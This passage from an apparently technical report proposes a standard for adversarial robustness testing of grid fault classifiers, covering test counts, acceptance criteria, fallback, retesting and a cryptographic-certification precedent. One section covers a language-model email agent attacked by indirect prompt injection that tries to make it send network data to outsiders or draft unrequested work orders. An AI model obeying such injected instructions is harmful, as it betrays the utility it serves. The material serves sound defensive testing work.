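A standard could require only the record, or it could also prescribe some of the entries. It seems reasonable to prescribe that the inner attack use the same channels and checks as the threat model, and that its steps be able to cross the whole budget, since neither requirement will become outdated quickly. In this example the steps can cross the budget, because 20 steps of 8 volts cover 160 volts and the range from −61.6 to 61.6 is 123.2 volts wide. A fixed minimum number of steps would add little, for the reasons given earlier.

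The list of omitted attacks tells the assessor where to start.

### Independent testing

The standard has to specify who tests the model, who chooses the tester and what the tester may see. The supplier could test its own model, hire a laboratory, or accept one the utility hires. For the second row of the rigour table, the utility in the illustration hires the laboratory and gives it two weeks. The laboratory gets the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the consistency check and the training record. It works on the utility's machines because the network layout is sensitive. It tests the model with faults the supplier has never seen.

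*Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) describes a classifier of grid events that researchers retrained on 940 original samples and an adversarial version of each. Afterwards, attacks fooled it only 5% of the time, even when they changed the data so much that a bad-data check would easily notice. But the attacks were built using a substitute model. Nobody appears to have tested the retrained classifier against an attacker with full access to it, and such an attacker's success rate could be much higher.

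The laboratory also has to build the consistency check into its attack. Otherwise it may report that the check stops every attack, when an attacker who plans for the check could get past it. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, researchers have already modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to include such a check.

In the illustration, the laboratory first uses one set of faults to find the most dangerous of the 14 devices and the best attack on it, starting with replayed readings. It then keeps the device and attack method the same and tests them on new faults. If it used the same faults for both stages, luck would make the chosen device look worse than it is, and the supplier could fairly object.

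### How many tests

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, this probability falls below 5% once n exceeds 298.07. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* calculates this threshold and rounds it up to 299. So 299 passes in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. As a quick check, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure (Quality Digest, 2017). For 99% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the model would have to pass 459 tests in a row.

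If the plan allows up to m failures, the laboratory needs the smallest n for which:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,0.01^{i}\,0.99^{\,n-i}\le 0.05$$

Allowing more failures requires more tests, but it also makes a good model more likely to pass. The last column shows how often a model would pass if its true failure rate were 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that the good model passes |
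| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

This good model would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time, so a confident supplier should prefer a longer one. The laboratory has to choose the plan before it starts. If it could begin with 299 tests and extend to 473 and then to 628 after failures, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

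The tests also have to be independent. The data set of Ardito and colleagues has 3,872 samples, which come from 968 combinations of zone, fault type and resistance, each recorded at four measuring points. A random draw of 299 samples would contain about 35 pairs that share a fault. Repeated attacks on the same fault aren't independent tests either.

The result applies only to the attacks and faults that the laboratory sampled. Suppose a classifier fails 1% of the time under the tested attack, but 60% of the time when someone replays old readings, which the test left out. If a tenth of real attackers replayed readings and the rest used the tested attack, the overall failure rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. But once attackers learned that replaying readings worked better, they would all do it, and the rate would rise to 60%. The confidence level doesn't protect against this, because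 a larger sample of the same attack would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

### Testing against safety limits without millions of images

Functional safety, the field that deals with failures of equipment people's lives depend on, sets limits far stricter than 1%. A 2023 survey of attacks and defences for safety-critical computer vision gives limits of 10⁻⁹ failures per second where a failure threatens life, and 10⁻⁶ where it could cause any harm. By the survey's estimate, checking such limits with ordinary test images would take between ten million and a trillion of them after every software change.

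As a shortcut, the survey proposes attacking a small set of images and dividing the number of errors by the processing time to get failures per second. The tester repeats this with several attacks and many settings, and rejects any model that doesn't consistently stay within the limit. In the survey's experiments, no defence helped against every attack, and 100 images and ten iterations per attack were enough to reject every configuration. Failure rates under attack reached roughly 0.1 per second on handwritten digits and 100 per second on CIFAR-10, at least 100,000 times the limit.

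This works well for rejecting a model early, but it can't justify approving one. If none of 100 attacked images fooled a model, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The survey also measures failures per second of computing, while a safety limit normally refers to time in operation. As the survey acknowledges, a faster computer therefore gives the same model a higher failure rate. The survey treats the rate under attack as an upper bound on the real one, but notes that a faster attack might exist, which would make its figure too low.

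The survey interprets the safety standards as requiring each component to pass without help from a separate detector. Under that interpretation, the fault classifier couldn't rely on the utility's consistency check. A standard has to specify whether each component must pass alone or only the whole system must pass. In the example, the utility tests the whole system and also asks the laboratory to report the result with the check switched off.

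### The acceptance criterion

Ardito and colleagues' original classifier identified the correct zone for only 71.3% of unaltered faults. If it had to answer every time and every wrong zone counted as a failure, adversarial training could not bring failures below 1% without also fixing those ordinary errors. The criterion therefore needs to define failure in a way that reflects the harm, and to let the model decline to answer. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) describes an attack detector that can abstain and pass uncertain cases to checks at the physical layer.

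In the illustration, a failure means that the system names a wrong zone without flagging the case for manual checking. Flagging everything would avoid all failures, so the criterion has to limit that too. It has four parts:

- Under attack, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The laboratory runs 473 tests and allows one failure.
- For each of the 44 combinations of zone and fault type, the rate is below 10% with the same confidence. This takes 46 tests per combination, with at most one failure in each.
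- The system flags at most 30% of attacked faults.
- It flags at most 10% of ordinary faults.

Two suppliers submit classifiers:

| Result | Supplier A | Supplier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in 473 attacked faults | 1 | 4 |
| Combinations with more than one failure | 0 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Attacked faults flagged | 22% | 9% |
| Ordinary faults flagged | 7% | 4% |
| Decision | Pass | Fail |

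Supplier B may well feel unfairly treated, because its observed failure rate of 0.85% is under the 1% limit and its classifier is easier to use. But four failures in 473 tests are compatible with a true rate below 1% and with one as high as about 1.9%, so strictly speaking the test is inconclusive. The grid-sensor tests that Goldstein reports have a separate "indeterminate" result for devices too close to the limit for the equipment to determine whether they pass. A standard for classifiers could do the same, but it would still have to say whether the utility may install the product. For a safety function, it seems right to treat an inconclusive result as a fail, because the supplier is the one making the claim.

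Supplier B can make its classifier flag more cases and try again. The laboratory then needs 473 new faults, because with the old ones the supplier could choose a setting that happens to flag the four its classifier missed.

### The fallback

The fallback clause covers what people do when the system flags a fault, the check raises an alarm, or the utility switches the classifier off. In the example, the dispatcher treats all four zones as dangerous, keeps the line dead, and finds the fault from customers' calls and crews' reports. The utility practises this twice a year with the classifier off.

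The standard also has to require enough staff to handle flagged faults by hand. If a storm causes 60 faults in a day and the system flags 30% of them, dispatchers have 18 to work through. An attacker who can't make the system give wrong answers may instead make it flag many faults, so the utility should staff for the 30% limit, not the 7% it sees on ordinary days.

A second detector can help decide when to fall back. In *CITADEL*, the strongest attack caused the classifier to mislabel fewer than 2.2% of jammed samples as harmless, and its changes to the signals pushed the second detector's scores above the alarm threshold. Attackers who split their budget between the two did worse against both. These results are encouraging, but they come from radio signals, so the fault classifier's two layers would need their own joint test.

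### Retests and expiry

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, has a clause headed "Life cycle triggers" in its chapter on testing, so the committee evidently expects more than one round. For the fault classifier, the triggers are:

- Any change to the weights, the preparation of inputs or the numerical precision
- Any change to the meters, the field devices or the links between them
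- A published attack that fits the threat model and that the laboratory didn't try
- Twice the usual share of flagged faults in any month
- A known or suspected attack on a customer's installation

Some of these require only part of the test. After a new attack appears, for example, the laboratory can run that attack alone and keep the rest of the result.

The result expires after two years even if none of this happens, because the utility may not hear of a new attack. A partial retest after a small change doesn't restart the two-year period. Once the result expires, the utility can't install the classifier anywhere new. It can keep using the classifier for up to a year in substations that already have it, as long as a person confirms every answer. The two-year limit is a judgement. Robustness certificates based on a proof could last longer, but they too lapse if the budget in volts changes.

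### A system that passes and is still unsafe

A year after Supplier A's classifier goes into service, the utility replaces its ageing radios with gateways that each serve four field devices. An attacker who breaks into a gateway now controls 12 channels instead of three. If the other 11 carry 80% of the weight in an estimate, the budget formula gives 16.8 + 33.6/0.2 = 184.8 volts, three times the budget used in the classifier's training and in the test it passed.

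The classifier hasn't changed, its certificate is valid and every figure in the test report is still correct. A retest clause that mentioned only the model would therefore not require a retest. The second trigger in the list does require one, because it covers the links between devices. The engineers who replace the radios may never have heard of adversarial training, but they need to know that the clause exists.

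An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose the attack always works on one type of fault in zone 4, which makes up 0.5% of all faults, and never works on anything else. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, which is within the limit set by the first part of the criterion. But an attacker could wait for that type of fault, or cause one. The second part catches this, because all 46 tests for that combination would fail. It adds 2,024 tests, which is practical in a simulator, and a model that fails 0.1% of the time in every combination would still pass all 44 about 96% of the time. Requiring 299 clean passes for every combination would be a mistake, because even a model that good would almost never meet the requirement.

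### If the component is a language-model agent

Suppose the utility also wants the email agent that reads contractors' messages and drafts work orders (see the section on language models). The eight items stay the same, but most of their entries change.

The threat model states the attacker's access and number of attempts rather than a budget in volts. It should cover indirect prompt injection, which CEN-CENELEC also define in their draft. A reasonable limit would be 20 emails per attacker before someone notices.

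A failure is an action, such as sending network data to an outsider or drafting a work order that nobody asked for. Each test is now a scenario, and the agent fails it if any of the 20 emails works. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker breaks fewer than 1% of scenarios, the agent must pass 299 scenarios without a failure, which takes 5,980 emails. The scenarios must also differ substantially from one another. Talluri describes AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection cases built on only 97 tasks. If cases that share a task tend to fail together, a perfect score might be little better evidence than passing 97 independent tests, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

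The criterion also needs a minimum completion rate under attack. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o, an older model, completed 69% of its tasks without injections and 45% with them.

Instead of specifying the inner attack, the training record describes who or what wrote the attacks, how the attacker learned and which defenders it practised on. Most utilities will buy an agent built on another company's model, so they may get only an outline of this information. The supplier should at least commit to a fixed version of the model, because an unannounced update would invalidate the test results.

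Skilled people also have to attack the agent by hand for a stated number of days. Their attempts build on one another, so the sampling arithmetic doesn't apply, and a single serious success should count as a fail. The test result might stay valid for six months instead of two years. Safety also has to depend more on the fallback than it does for the classifier. The agent drafts work orders, a person issues them, and the agent can't send anything outside the company.

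### Which bodies could write each part

| Part | Body | What it could build on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the threat model | ISO/IEC | The threat guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 |
| Minimum attacker and level of rigour | IEC | The attacker descriptions in IEC 62443 |
| Training record | CEN-CENELEC | Clause 12.6 of the draft, on documenting measures and testing |
| Test procedure | ETSI | The planned specification TS 104 216 |
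| List of current attacks | NIST | Its taxonomy of attacks |
| Acceptance criterion | IEC, sector by sector | Sensor tolerances in its equipment standards |
| Fallback | IEC, with the sector's regulator | Existing plans for manual operation |
| Retests and expiry | CEN-CENELEC, and whoever issues the certificates | Clause 11.2 of the draft, on life-cycle triggers |

IEC has the hardest part because its committees would have to agree on numbers, but it is also the body whose members know what a voltage transformer can do. CEN-CENELEC's draft may be useful beyond its legal purpose, because its first principle allows people to apply it to systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. A utility could therefore cite it without first settling whether the fault classifier is a safety component.

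The electricity industry has set limits this way before. The sensors in Goldstein's report are phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed measurements across a grid. NIST began testing them in 2006. When the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, revised its standard in 2011, it based many of the new limits on those tests. NIST then invited every known manufacturer to submit products, and many manufacturers upgraded theirs after seeing the results. The IEEE adjusted some of the limits in 2014. A sector body could do the same with fault classifiers by testing what suppliers already sell, publishing the range of results without naming suppliers, and basing the first limit on that range.

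### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptography offers the best precedent for thresholds that rise as attacks improve. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes a scheme that the United States and Canada run jointly. Accredited independent laboratories test each cryptographic module (the hardware or software that does the encryption), and the programme reviews their reports. A validated module goes on an active list for five years, or two years for an interim validation. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography, and the programme treats unvalidated encryption as no protection.

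Several of its rules would carry over to classifiers almost unchanged:

- Minor updates don't extend a certificate. NIST stopped resetting the expiry date for them in 2017.
- When NIST withdraws a technique, the products that use it lose their active status. NIST planned this for modules with older methods of encrypting keys.
- Old certificates become "historical" before they become useless. As NIST's *Validated Modules* explains, agencies shouldn't put historical modules in new systems, but may keep them in existing ones after weighing the risk. A revoked certificate no longer counts.
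- A certificate covers a module and a version, which may be only one part of a product. Buyers should ask for a signed letter with the certificate number and check it against the public list.

A separate document sets the thresholds, so NIST can change them without rewriting the rest. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft of its third revision since 2011, classifies each algorithm as acceptable, deprecated, disallowed, or for legacy use only. People may still use a deprecated algorithm, but at some risk. The draft also discusses raising the minimum security strength from 112 to 128 bits.

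This year's attacks on RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, show the benefit of moving early. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he used the language model Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number on 19 September. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second record in 16 days. The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a practical way to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys. AI agents have since cut the cost further, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. But those keys were already being phased out, and Kovacs describes keys of 2,048 bits and more as still secure.

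Adversarial training has no comparable margin. In cryptography, each extra bit of security strength doubles the attacker's work, so going from 112 to 128 bits multiplies it by 65,536. Nobody knows how to train a classifier that is 65,536 times harder to fool, and doubling the number of PGD steps doesn't double the attacker's work. Better attacks have also defeated published defences far more abruptly than they have weakened RSA. A body that applied the cryptographic scheme to classifiers would therefore need certificates that last less than five years and can be revoked within days.
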